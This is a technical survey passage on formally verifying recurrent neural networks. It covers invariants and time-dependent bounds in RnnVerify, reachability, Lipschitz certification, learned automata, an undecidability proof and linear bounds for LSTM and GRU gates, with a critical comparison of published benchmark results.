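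Both closed-loop studies start with a hidden state of zero. This is not enough to check what a trained agent does in a particular situation, such as when it is close to an obstacle, because the agent may have arrived there in many ways, each of which leaves a different hidden state. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore defines the problem over all hidden states that can occur in that situation. It also poses the problem of computing what share of them leads to a violation, and proves that doing this exactly is #P-hard. The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to NP problems, which is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists.

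## Invariants and guarantees for any number of steps

The methods of the previous section do more work as the sequence gets longer, even if the network does nothing new. For the two-unit network used there as an example, with $h_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t-h_{t-1})$ and $k_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1})$, a short argument covers all steps at once. Suppose that $h_{t-1}$ lies between 0 and 1. Since $x_t$ is at most 1, $h_t$ also lies between 0 and 1, and the output is

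$$h_t+k_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t-h_{t-1})+h_{t-1}=\max(x_t,h_{t-1})\le1 .$$

The initial hidden state of 0 satisfies the assumption, and every step preserves the assumption. The output therefore stays at or below 1 for any number of steps.

The condition $0\le h\le1$ is an inductive invariant, which means that it holds at the start and every step preserves it. To use an invariant, a verifier must prove both facts and show that no state satisfying the invariant gives an unsafe output. Each proof concerns at most one step of the network, so a verifier for feedforward networks can carry it out, but finding a suitable invariant is hard.

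### Bounds that grow with time

Some networks have no constant bound. For example, the value of the single neuron $h_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1}+x_t)$, with inputs between −3 and 3, can rise by 3 at every step. RnnVerify, a tool by Jacoby and colleagues, therefore looks for bounds that are functions of time.

The tool first turns the recurrent network into a "snapshot network", a feedforward network that represents one unspecified time step. Each memory unit becomes an ordinary input $m$, which stands for the state from the step before, and the time $t$ becomes an extra input. The snapshot network is thus only one neuron larger than the original, however long the sequence is. For a single memory unit, RnnVerify looks for a slope $\alpha$ such that

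$$m\le\alpha\,(t-1).$$

At $t=1$ the memory is 0, so the bound holds at the start. The tool then uses Marabou, its feedforward verifier, to check whether any values allowed by the bound lead to a new state above $\alpha t$. If so, the slope $\alpha$ is too small. Otherwise, the bound is an invariant, and the tool checks whether it rules out every unsafe output. If it does not, the slope is too large.

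Suppose the output must stay below 16 for five steps. A binary search for the slope between −8 and 8 would go as follows:

| Slope | Largest new state | Does every step preserve the bound? | Output limit at step 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | no | – | too small |
| 4 | $4t-1$ | yes | 19 | too large |
| 2 | $2t+1$ | no | – | too small |
| 3 | $3t$ | yes | 15 | proved |

Any slope of at least 3 and less than 3.25 would give a proof. The invariant $m\le3(t-1)$ holds at every step, but the property fails at step 6, where the output can reach 18. RnnVerify therefore includes a maximum number of steps in each query, and its proof covers all steps up to that number.

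### Several memory units

When a layer has several memory units, the slopes depend on one another. For example, a layer might have units $h$ and $k$, with $h_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1}+k_{t-1}-x_t)$ and inputs between −3 and 3. If $k$ is always 0, a slope of 8 for $h$ passes the check, since $8(t-1)+3\le8t$. If the slope for $k$ is 2, the new value of $h$ can be as large as $10(t-1)+3$, which exceeds $8t$ from the fourth step on. The tool then has to raise the slope for $h$, which may invalidate the slope for $k$.

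RnnVerify finds the initial slopes for such a layer with a mixed-integer program that jointly makes all the bounds as tight as possible. The program repeats its constraints for every time step, so part of the work still grows with the length of the sequence. But it covers only one layer at a time, and Jacoby and colleagues report that it was never the bottleneck.

A bound can be true without being inductive, and an example in the appendix by Jacoby and colleagues shows how easy this is to miss. A second memory unit adds up the states of the single neuron above, so after five steps it can hold at most $3+6+9+12+15=45$. They give $9(t-1)$ as an invariant for this unit and use it to prove that the output stays below 60. The bound is true for all five steps, but the bounds at one step do not always imply it at the next. At $t=4$ it allows a memory value of 27, and the first unit can add 12, which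 gives 39 and exceeds the new limit of 36. These two values cannot occur together in the real network, but the separate bounds do not rule out the combination. Passing the check up to step 5 requires a slope of at least 12, and the output limit is then 63, too high to prove the property.

### How well linear bounds worked

Jacoby and colleagues introduced the six speaker-recognition networks on which Tran and colleagues later tested star sets. They used 25 inputs per network and every length from 2 to 20 steps, for a total of 2,850 queries. RnnVerify proved 1,919 (67%) and could not decide the other 931. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 95 minutes.

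On a smaller network with one hidden layer, RnnVerify needed 2.5 seconds for a sequence of 180 steps. RNSVerify, which unrolls the network, had not finished after 24 hours.

RnnVerify proved fewer cases as sequences got longer. For the network with a single layer of four memory units, it proved all 25 cases at 8 steps, 14 at 10 and 12 at 20. Jacoby and colleagues attribute this to the linear bounds, which keep growing while the actual states usually do not. The two-unit network at the start of this section shows the problem. Its state $h$ never exceeds 1, but a bound of the form $\alpha(t-1)$ has no constant term, and the smallest slope that works is 1. At step 20 the bound allows a memory value of 19, so the best limit it gives on the output is 19 instead of 1.

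### The conflict with the star results

On the smaller network, RnnVerify reported all 25 inputs robust at every length from 2 to 20 steps. Tran and colleagues used exact stars to show that 12 of these inputs are not robust at 20 steps. For the first input, speaker 10 can overtake speaker 1. Their approximate method returned "unknown" for the inputs that are not robust. When they raised the radius from 0.01 to 1, RnnVerify still reported all 25 inputs robust.

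Part of the conflict may arise because the two papers check different properties. Jacoby and colleagues check only whether the speaker with the second-highest original score can overtake the winner, while Tran and colleagues check whether the winner can change at all. If the third-placed speaker overtakes the winner, the network violates Tran's property but may still satisfy Jacoby's. This could also explain why RNSVerify, a complete method, agreed with RnnVerify on every query in the 2020 comparison.

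However, the difference between the questions does not easily explain the result at radius 1. If changes of 0.01 can alter the answer for 12 inputs, it is hard to believe that changes a hundred times as large do not let the runner-up overtake the winner for any of the 25. An error in RnnVerify, or in how the queries were passed to it, is more likely. Jacoby and colleagues mention numerical instability in the underlying solvers, but only to explain a few cases where the number of proofs rose again at a greater length.

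Tran and colleagues do not publish a counterexample to the narrower question, so they have not strictly shown that RnnVerify is unsound. One could check by running the network on their counterexample sequences and comparing the scores of the original winner and runner-up. If the runner-up scores higher on any sequence, RnnVerify's answer was wrong. Jacoby and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply or a correction.

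### What the counts are worth

For the six larger networks, Tran and colleagues report that RnnVerify proved 2,191 of the 2,850 queries, while the approximate star method proved 2,463 without relaxation and 1,978 with full relaxation. The RnnVerify figure seems to be a mistake, because the results in their tables add up to about 1,918, nearly the same as the 1,919 that Jacoby and colleagues had reported. With the lower figure, the star method without relaxation proved about 28% more queries than RnnVerify, instead of the stated 12.5%, and the fully relaxed version also proved slightly more.

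The totals hide a large difference between networks:

| Memory units per layer | RnnVerify, 5 steps | Star, 5 steps | RnnVerify, 20 steps | Star, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 23 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 23 | 25 | 9 |
| 4 | 25 | 24 | 12 | 25 |
| 4 and 2 | 19 | 22 | 15 | 18 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 21 |
| 8 | 2 | 22 | 2 | 17 |

The number of proofs measures precision only if the proofs are correct, since a program that always printed "robust" would score 2,850. The usual check is to search for counterexamples, but *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) points out that benchmarks typically provide no known answer for hard cases where nobody has found a counterexample.

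The star method's lead on the four networks with more memory units is probably real despite these doubts, because RnnVerify had an easier question, with one rival speaker instead of 19, and any false proofs would only raise its count. RnnVerify's lead on the other two networks is much less certain. It could come from false proofs or the easier question, but it could also be a real advantage, because Marabou analyses the feedforward layers exactly while the star method relaxes them.

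### Growing a set until it stops changing

RnnVerify chooses the form of the invariant in advance. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, instead grow a set of states until it contains everything that one more step can produce. Their procedure

1. starts with a polytope $P$, a bounded set with flat faces;
2. computes the set $Q$ of states that one step can reach from $P$;
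3. stops if $Q$ lies inside $P$, because $P$ is then an invariant;
4. otherwise enlarges $P$ until it also contains $Q$, and repeats.

If $P$ grows into the unsafe region, the procedure abandons this attempt, takes one exact step forward and starts again from the resulting polytopes.

For the unit $h_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t-h_{t-1})$ from the opening example, the set starts as the single point 0 and grows to $[0,1]$ after one step. The next step adds nothing outside $[0,1]$, so the search ends with the same invariant we found by hand. For the neuron that adds up its inputs, the set grows to $[0,3]$, $[0,6]$, $[0,9]$ and never stops growing.

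The search can also fail to end when an invariant exists. With $h_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12h_{t-1}+x_t)$ and inputs between −1 and 1, the upper limit goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2 but never reaching it, although $[0,2]$ is an invariant. A technique called widening forces such searches to end by enlarging the set further, for example by dropping a constraint that keeps moving, which here would remove the upper limit. Zhang and colleagues use a milder rule that moves each face of $P$ outward just far enough to include $Q$.

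They applied the method to a network with seven memory units that imitates a psychological experiment in which a person watches moving dots and then reports whether most of them went left or right. The network waits for 10 steps, receives noisy evidence for 50 steps and must respond during the final 50. The inputs follow different rules in each phase, so an invariant applies only within one phase. It would hold however long that phase lasted, but they tested only this 110-step version.

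One property says that the network chooses the correct side if all the evidence points that way. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 30 ranges of evidence, with a limit of 100 minutes on a single thread for each. Simple interval bounds could decide 19 of the ranges. These are the numbers that each method solved:

| Method | Easy, of 19 | Hard, positive evidence, of 8 | Hard, negative evidence, of 3 |
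|---|---|---|---|
| Polytopes, step by step | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| Polytopes with invariants | 19 | 8 | 0 |
| NNV, exact stars | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| NNV, approximate | 19 | 3 | 3 |

On the hard positive ranges, the number of polytopes grew too quickly for exact methods, and an invariant removed the need to follow most of them. On the hard negative ranges, the polytopes themselves became too complicated, with about 100,000 faces within 15 steps. NNV solved these ranges in half a second because stars are stored without a list of their faces. However, checking whether one star contains another takes a lot of computation, and the search for an invariant requires this check in every round.

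The other property concerned a single strong signal against the rest of the evidence. Exact stars solved 29 of 48 ranges and the invariant method solved 23, so invariants are not always the better choice.

The result is a proof rather than a probability, but it relies on floating-point arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that numerical errors in the solvers affect their results, but believe these errors are insignificant. They also tried a tool that uses exact arithmetic, which solved versions of the first property but took more than 20 hours.

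### Invariants for agents

A controller that runs indefinitely should always keep the system within a safe set $C$. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, test whether $C$ is itself an invariant. They first compute a set that contains every action the recurrent network could output after any history of observations from $C$. Then they use a mixed-integer program to check whether any of these actions, taken in any state in $C$, can lead out of it.

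For example, let the position of a cart change according to $s_{t+1}=\tfrac12s_t+a_t$, and let $C$ be the interval from −1 to 1. If the network can only output actions between −0.5 and 0.5, every position in $C$ leads to a position in $C$, so a cart that starts there stays there forever. If the network can output 0.6, the check fails, because $s=1$ would lead to 1.1. It fails even if the network never outputs 0.6 at $s=1$, because the method treats states and actions as independent.

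The method is therefore sound but incomplete, and its guarantee holds for any number of steps. Hosseini and Lomuscio present the algorithm without experiments, so it is unclear how often the check succeeds for trained agents.

### Limits on how much a network can amplify a change

A verifier can also bound how strongly the network responds to any change in its inputs. A number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of $f$ if

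$$\|f(v_2)-f(v_1)\|_2\le L\,\|v_2-v_1\|_2$$

for all inputs $v_1$ and $v_2$, where the norm is ordinary Euclidean length. In the speaker example, 800 numbers can each change by 0.01, so the whole disturbance has a length of at most $0.01\sqrt{800}\approx0.28$. With $L=1$, the difference between any two scores could change by at most $0.28\sqrt2=0.4$. If the winner originally leads by more than 0.4, the answer cannot change.

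Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute such a constant for a network unrolled over $N$ steps. They use the fact that common activation functions have slopes between 0 and 1. If the input of a neuron changes by $b$, its output changes by some amount $a$ between 0 and $b$, so

$$a\,(b-a)\ge0 .$$

To prove that a single neuron has Lipschitz constant $L$, one has to show that $a^2-L^2b^2\le0$. Adding twice the inequality above can only increase the left-hand side, and for $L=1$ it gives

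$$a^2-b^2+2a(b-a)=-(a-b)^2\le0 .$$

This proves the bound. For a whole network, each neuron at each time step has its own inequality and multiplier. Solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem over matrices, gives multipliers that yield the smallest provable $L$.

The proof covers all inputs, but only for sequences of length $N$. Whether a bound exists for unlimited length depends on the network. In $h_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(w\,h_{t-1}+x_t)$ with $w$ between 0 and 1, a change made $k$ steps ago alters the current state by at most $w^k$ times its size. The Lipschitz constant stays below $\sqrt{4/3}\approx1.15$ for any length if $w=0.5$, but grows as $\sqrt{N+1}$ if $w=1$, because earlier changes can then persist at full size. Hamelbeck and Schiffer therefore train their networks under a stability constraint.

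The last formula has a "+1" because the initial hidden state counts as part of the input. This matters for controllers that restart their prediction model frequently, because the first hidden state may be wrong after each restart.

For networks that predict water levels in a system of tanks, the certified constant exceeded the largest amplification found by sampling by about 1% on short sequences and about 30% on long ones. Sampling can only underestimate the true constant, so the certified constant exceeds the true one by at most these percentages. Restricting the inputs to their known ranges improved the bounds only modestly.

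### Automata learned from a network

Another approach applies to networks that read symbols from a finite list and answer yes or no. Bollig gives the example of a spam filter that reads an email word by word. Mayr and Yovine learned a finite automaton that imitates such a network. An automaton has a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, so standard algorithms can check its behaviour on strings of any length.

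The learning algorithm runs the network on chosen strings and builds an automaton that gives the same answers. It then has to find out whether the two agree on all other strings. No exact test is available, so it compares them on random strings and revises the automaton if it finds a disagreement. If they actually disagree on more than a share $\epsilon$ of strings, $n$ random strings will all miss the disagreement with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n\le e^{-\epsilon n}$. To keep the total probability of error below $\delta$ over many rounds, the algorithm can use

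$$n_i=\frac1\epsilon\left(\ln\frac1\delta+i\ln2\right)$$

strings in round $i$. With $\epsilon=\delta=0.001$, the first round needs about 7,600 strings and the tenth about 13,800.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues direct the learning towards a particular property. Whenever the current automaton violates the property, they run the network on the violating string. If the network gives the same answer, the string is a counterexample for the network too; otherwise, they use it to improve the automaton.

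A counterexample found this way proves that the network violates the property, but a favourable verdict is only statistical. The verdict has no fixed limit on string length, but it depends on how the random strings are drawn. If each string continues after every symbol with probability 0.9, fewer than 0.003% of strings are longer than 100 symbols. The network could violate the property on all of them and still meet a guarantee that allows errors on 0.1% of strings.

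### What no algorithm can decide

The gaps in all these methods have a theoretical cause. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent ReLU network with a sigmoid output and rational weights, whether some input string of any length gives an output of at least one half. The same holds if the output must be greater than one half, or exactly one half. The proof assumes that the network calculates with unlimited precision.

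It starts from Post's correspondence problem. Each letter of an alphabet stands for two binary words, and the question is whether some string of letters produces the same result with both sets of words. If $a$ stands for 1 and 11, and $b$ for 11 and 1, the string $ab$ is a solution, since both sets of words give 111. The problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case, because there is no limit on how long the shortest solution might be.

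A recurrent system can store a binary word as a fraction. Reading the digit $u$ changes the stored number $p$ to

$$p'=\frac{p+u}{2} .$$

Starting from 0, the digits 1, 1 and 0 give 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which is 0.011 in binary, the digits in reverse order. Bollig first builds this calculation into a probabilistic automaton, whose states have probabilities that change with each symbol. One automaton stores the first version of the string as $p_1$ and another stores the second as $p_2$. A combination of the two accepts the string with probability

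$$q=\tfrac12\,(p_1+1-p_2),$$

which is exactly one half if and only if the versions agree. (The proof makes every word start with 1, so that different words never give the same fraction.) To turn "exactly one half" into a threshold, a further automaton computes $q(1-q)$, which reaches its maximum of one quarter only at $q=\tfrac12$.

Finally, a ReLU network simulates the automaton with one memory unit for each state. The automaton uses different transition probabilities for each symbol, but the network has only one weight matrix. Bollig therefore splits the states so that each can be entered on only one symbol. Every unit has a bias of −1, and the input symbol that matches its state adds 1. With any other symbol, the sum is zero or negative, so ReLU sets the unit to 0. The output layer subtracts the threshold, so the sigmoid gives one half exactly at the threshold.

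An algorithm that could verify every such network over unlimited time could therefore solve all of these puzzles. A verifier may still find an invariant for a particular network, but no search can settle every case. Undecidability does not require a recurrent network if the environment supplies the memory. Hosseini and Lomuscio cite a result that checking general properties over unlimited time, expressed in a standard branching-time logic, is undecidable even for agents with feedforward networks.

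The assumption of exact arithmetic is essential. The stored fraction needs another binary digit for every digit the network reads, while a double-precision number holds only 53. If the memory units could output only 0 or 1, a network with $n$ of them would have at most $2^n$ hidden states, and a verifier could examine them all. Bollig sets the decidability of this case as an exercise. The same reasoning applies to any network on a real computer, because its memory can take only finitely many values. But eight memory units of 32 bits each allow up to $2^{256}$ hidden states (about $10^{77}$), so an exhaustive search is possible only in principle.

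## Tanh, LSTM and GRU networks: bounding curved functions over time

The exact methods for ReLU networks work because ReLU consists of two straight pieces. Many recurrent networks instead use the sigmoid function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which rises from 0 to 1, and tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. Both are curved, and no finite number of splits makes them linear, so verifiers for these networks over-approximate.

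A plain tanh network is the easier case, because each neuron still applies a curve to one number and two lines can enclose it. For inputs between −1 and 1,

$$0.816\,y-0.055\;\le\;\tanh(y)\;\le\;0.816\,y+0.055 .$$

A verifier can substitute these bounding lines backwards through the time steps, as it does for ReLU. LSTM and GRU cells are harder because they also multiply curved functions together.

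### The equations and their hard terms

An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, a cell state $c_t$ for long-term memory and a hidden state $h_t$. At each step it computes three gates and a candidate for the new memory:

$$\begin{aligned}
f_t&=\sigma(W_fx_t+U_fh_{t-1}+b_f), & i_t&=\sigma(W_ix_t+U_ih_{t-1}+b_i),\\
o_t&=\sigma(W_ox_t+U_oh_{t-1}+b_o), & g_t&=\tanh(W_gx_t+U_gh_{t-1}+b_g).
\end{aligned}$$

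It then updates the two states:

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much old memory survives, the input gate $i_t$ how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the memory the hidden state shows.

A GRU has no separate cell state. In its usual form it computes an update gate $z_t$ and a reset gate $r_t$ in the same way as the gates above, and then

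$$n_t=\tanh\!\big(W_nx_t+b_n+r_t\odot(U_nh_{t-1}+b'_n)\big),\qquad h_t=(1-z_t)\odot n_t+z_t\odot h_{t-1}.$$

Since $1-\sigma(x)=\sigma(-x)$, every product in an LSTM or GRU cell has one of two forms, $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ or $\sigma(x)\,y$. The graph of each is a curved surface, so a verifier needs one plane above it and one below to bound it.

### Bounding one product

Let $x$ and $y$ both lie between −1 and 1. Then $s=\sigma(x)$ lies between 0.269 and 0.731, and $t=\tanh(y)$ lies between −0.762 and 0.762. Interval arithmetic multiplies the largest values and bounds the product $st$ by 0.557 everywhere, even at $x=y=0$, where the true value is 0.

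A bound that is linear in the two factors does better. Neither $s-0.269$ nor $0.762-t$ can be negative, so their product cannot be either. Multiplying it out gives

$$s\,t\;\le\;0.762\,s+0.269\,t-0.205 .$$

The right-hand side is 0.176 at $x=y=0$, where $s=0.5$ and $t=0$. But $s$ and $t$ are still curved functions of $x$ and $y$, and replacing them with straight upper lines, such as the one for tanh above, raises the bound at the centre to about 0.194.

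Fitting a plane directly to the surface avoids this extra loss. For example,

$$\sigma(x)\tanh(y)\;\le\;0.1\,x+0.28\,y+0.177$$

holds on the whole square. No plane can be much lower at the centre, because the centre is halfway between the corners $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The surface has heights 0.557 and −0.205 there, and any plane above both must be at least 0.176 high in the middle.

### Why the gap compounds

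The forget gate passes part of any error in $c_{t-1}$ on to $c_t$, and the two products in the update add new error. Suppose each step adds 0.1. If the forget gate keeps half of the old memory, the total error stays below 0.2. If it keeps 95%, the error reaches about 1.3 after 20 steps. An LSTM cell retains information over many steps only while its forget gate stays close to 1, so the cells with the longest memory are the hardest to bound.

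Wider ranges also loosen the next planes, as they do for triangles. The hidden state feeds all three gates and the candidate at the next step.

The hidden state of an LSTM always lies between −1 and 1, so its bounds cannot grow without limit as they can in a ReLU network, but they can still become too wide to be useful. Once the computed range of a cell state is −3 to 3, for example, its tanh ranges over almost all of −1 to 1, which is barely narrower than the range of tanh for any input.

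### POPQORN: the first planes for gates

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guaranteed robustness bounds for LSTM and GRU classifiers. The method uses gradient descent to search for two planes that bound each product from above and below, then substitutes the planes backwards from the output to the inputs at every time step. A binary search finds the largest perturbation radius for which the correct class provably keeps the highest score.

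The tests used MNIST digits, with each image cut into 4, 7 or 14 slices that the network reads in turn. Every pixel in every slice could change. The table compares the average certified radius with the average size of the changes that an attack needed. The true limit of robustness lies between the two.

| Steps | LSTM units | Certified radius | Radius of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 0.0202 | 0.255 |
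| 4 | 128 | 0.0218 | 0.330 |
| 7 | 32 | 0.0165 | 0.264 |
| 14 | 32 | 0.0099 | 0.315 |

The ratio between the two columns grows from about 13 at 4 steps to 32 at 14 steps. Since attacks did not get easier with length, the certified radius falls mostly because the bounds get looser. The gates did not reduce the certified radius at these lengths, as plain recurrent networks with 32 units had slightly smaller radii of 0.0190, 0.0131 and 0.0083.

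The computation was slow. With 16 graphics cards, 1,000 images took about four hours at 4 steps and about a day at 14 steps. Per image, that is roughly 4 minutes of one card's time at 4 steps and 23 minutes at 14.

Ko and colleagues also computed a certified radius for one time step at a time, keeping the others fixed, to see which parts of a sequence matter most. In a network that sorts questions by topic, the three most sensitive words included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in a question about a place. The radius measures distance between the vectors that represent words, so a certificate covers a replacement word only if its vector lies within that distance of the original word's vector.

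### Cert-RNN and Prover

Two systems improved on these planes in 2021. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, describe one, Cert-RNN, as a zonotope-based method that uses tangents to bound sigmoid and tanh more tightly and handles the products case by case. They report that it outperformed POPQORN.

The other system was Prover, by Ryou and colleagues, which replaces the gradient search with a small linear program. To find a lower plane $Ax+By+C$ for a product, Prover

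1. draws random points, 100 in the experiments, from the rectangle of possible $x$ and $y$;
2. solves a linear program for the $A$, $B$ and $C$ that bring the plane as close as possible to the surface at these points without rising above it;
3. computes how far the plane rises above the surface anywhere else in the rectangle;
4. lowers the plane by that amount.

The last two steps make the bound sound. The largest violation can occur only at a corner, at a point on an edge where the derivative along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both partial derivatives are zero. For $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, finding these points requires solving quadratic equations on the edges and one equation of degree four in the interior. For $\sigma(x)\,y$, the interior needs no check because every stationary point there is a saddle.

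The plane closest to the surface is not always best for the final proof, just as the lower line with the smallest area is not always best for ReLU. Prover therefore computes five candidates, one from points in the whole rectangle and four from points in the triangles on either side of each diagonal. Any weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve the bound on the difference between two class scores.

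Ryou and colleagues illustrate this with a single LSTM step and two units. Every gate of the first unit receives $x$, and every gate of the second receives $0.5x+1$. They try to prove that the second unit's output exceeds the first's for every $x$ between −1.2 and 1.2. Single planes give a lower bound of −0.11 on the difference, so the proof fails, while weighted planes give 0.01, which is just enough. The true minimum is about 0.10, at $x=1.2$, so even the better bound loses most of the margin after one step.

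On MNIST, they let every pixel change by up to 0.01 and tested 100 correctly classified images per network:

| Steps | Units per layer | Layers | Proved, single planes | Proved, weighted planes | Seconds, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 |

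Weighting the planes compensates for extra layers, but much less for extra steps. Even with weighted planes, going from 4 to 7 steps reduced the share of images proved robust by 28 percentage points. Weighting also helps more at larger radii. On the two-layer network with a radius of 0.013, 39% of the images were proved robust with single planes and 89% with weighted planes.

In a comparison on ten images with 7 steps, Prover certified larger radii than POPQORN for every slice. When the first slice could change, the hardest case, Prover took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 with weighted planes, while POPQORN took 2,160. The largest network in the study had four layers of 256 units and recognised six physical activities from a phone's motion sensors. On this network, Prover again certified more inputs with weighted planes than with single planes at every radius.

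### From raw sound to the network

A speech classifier usually takes as input the energy in several frequency bands, computed over short frames of the recording. Ryou and colleagues include these computations in the proof, so the input set consists of changes to the recording itself. Linear bounds are exact for most of the steps, which are matrix multiplications, but not for the square and the logarithm.

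The lower bound on the square must not be negative, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. If $x$ lies between 1 and 4, the tangent to $x^2$ at the midpoint is a valid lower bound, but it equals −1.25 at $x=1$. Prover instead chooses a tangent close to $4x-4$, which is just above zero at $x=1$.

On a dataset of spoken digits (FSDD), the single-plane version verified 70% of recordings at a noise level of −80 decibels. Replacing the linear bounds for the square and the logarithm with simple intervals reduced the share to 20%. The network had two LSTM layers of 32 units, and the recordings averaged about 15 frames.

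The noise levels are relative to the loudest sample in the recording. At −80 decibels, each sample can change by one ten-thousandth of that peak. A 16-bit recording that uses the full range has 32,767 levels on either side of zero, so each sample can change by about three levels at −80 decibels and about one level at −90 decibels.

On Google Speech Commands (GSC), which has 35 different words, the radii had to be smaller still. For a network with two layers of 50 units, weighted planes proved 75% of recordings robust at −110 decibels and 46% at −100. These changes are a tenth and a third of one level in a 16-bit file, too small for the file to store. A verifier could therefore process a complete speech classifier, but at radii far below audible noise.

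### Truncated prisms

In November 2025, Lin and colleagues revisited the choice of planes with a verifier called DeepPrism. The upper and lower planes and vertical walls along the rectangle's four sides enclose a truncated rectangular prism, a box with slanted ends. Its volume is the area of the rectangle times the gap between the planes at the centre. DeepPrism minimises a weighted sum of this gap and a measure of the planes' tilt. The tilt measure is a proxy for the prism's surface area.

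The best upper plane is the same whether or not the program also chooses the lower one, because the gap at the centre is the height of the upper plane minus the height of the lower one, and no constraint links the two. This contradicts Lin and colleagues' argument that earlier methods lose precision by choosing the planes separately, while the volume ties them together. Minimising the volume is also the same as minimising the average distance to the surface, which Prover already does approximately at its sampled points, so the new part of the method is the penalty on tilt.

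The penalty can change the result considerably. With the weight of 0.674 that Lin and colleagues chose by search, the upper plane for the example above becomes roughly

$$0.15\,x+0.15\,y+0.26 .$$

The enclosure with flatter planes is 0.26 high at the centre instead of 0.177, so it encloses more volume, but its largest coefficient is about half as large. In a recurrent network these coefficients multiply the errors from earlier steps, which is a likely reason flatter planes help.

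The gains on MNIST were large. This table shows how many of 100 images were proved at a radius of 0.012, with a single pair of planes per product. RNN-Guard is a 2023 method based on a variant of zonotopes.

| Steps | Units per layer | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53 | 81 | 88 |
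| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

DeepPrism took between 1.8 and 6.2 seconds per image, slightly longer than Prover's single-plane version. The improvement nearly disappeared on speech. At −80 decibels, DeepPrism proved 72% of the spoken digits and Prover proved 70%, while both proved 3% of the Google commands. On short film reviews, with a radius of 0.05 in word-vector space, DeepPrism proved 84% and Prover 77%.

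The advantage also becomes small once both tools combine several planes. How the verifier divides the rectangle then matters more than the objective. Lin and colleagues compared several divisions on the network with 4 steps and two layers of 32 units:

| Radius | Four triangles, as in Prover | Four rectangles | Sixteen rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 90 | 97 | 97 |
| 0.014 | 72 | 93 | 96 |
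| 0.017 | 45 | 65 | 76 |
| 0.020 | 20 | 54 | 64 |

At a radius of 0.014, sixteen rectangles took 39 seconds per image and four took 20. Finer divisions helped much less on the network with 7 steps, where the number of proofs at the same radius rose only from 20 with triangles to 32 with sixteen rectangles. On the Google commands at −100 decibels, sixteen rectangles raised the share proved from 52% to 67% but took nearly eight minutes per recording.

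### Star sets for gated cells

A star set can use the same planes. The verifier introduces a new predicate variable for each product and adds the planes as constraints. A star can keep several planes for the same product, whereas linear bound propagation must combine them into one weighted average. But each LSTM unit computes three products per step, so 32 units over 20 steps would add 1,920 variables, and every later linear program would have to include them.

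*Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (Pal and Johnson, 2023) extended NNV to LSTM networks. One of its networks distinguishes white, brown and pink noise from two features per time step. Two others, one of which begins with convolutional layers, classify recordings of Japanese vowels by nine speakers. These recordings have 7 to 29 time steps with 12 numbers per step, and are the longest LSTM sequences among the star-based studies.

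The disturbances were large, from 50 to 90% of the mean value. For the vowel network without convolutions, all recordings were reportedly robust when only one step could change. When every number at every step could change, 75% of recordings were robust at a disturbance of 50%, and 8% at a disturbance of 90%. Verifying all the recordings took about one second in total.

These results are doubtful because the method rests on a false statement about products. Pal and Johnson define the entry-by-entry product of two stars as another star, with the product of the two centres as its centre and the original generators of both stars. But

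$$(c_1+V_1\alpha)\odot(c_2+V_2\beta)$$

also contains terms in which entries of $\alpha$ multiply entries of $\beta$, and a star has no such terms. Take two numbers, $1+\alpha$ and $1+\beta$, with both variables between −1 and 1. Their product can be as large as 4. A star with centre 1 and the two original generators contains only the numbers $1+\alpha+\beta$, which never exceed 3. A verifier that used it could miss a violation.

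The reported shares give another reason to doubt the analysis. At a disturbance of 50%, the study found 68% of the vowel recordings robust when one feature could change at every step, but 75% when all twelve could. If the radius was the same in both tests, the second input set contains the first, so an exact analysis could not find more robust recordings for the second. The study calls its analysis exact, but its figures should not count as proofs unless someone confirms them with sound bounds for the products.

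In StarV, Tran and colleagues handle the products more carefully by over-approximating each combination of activation functions as one surface in three dimensions. Their SparseStar format removes redundant generators and stores the constraints as a sparse matrix, much as SparseImageStar stores the generators of image sets.

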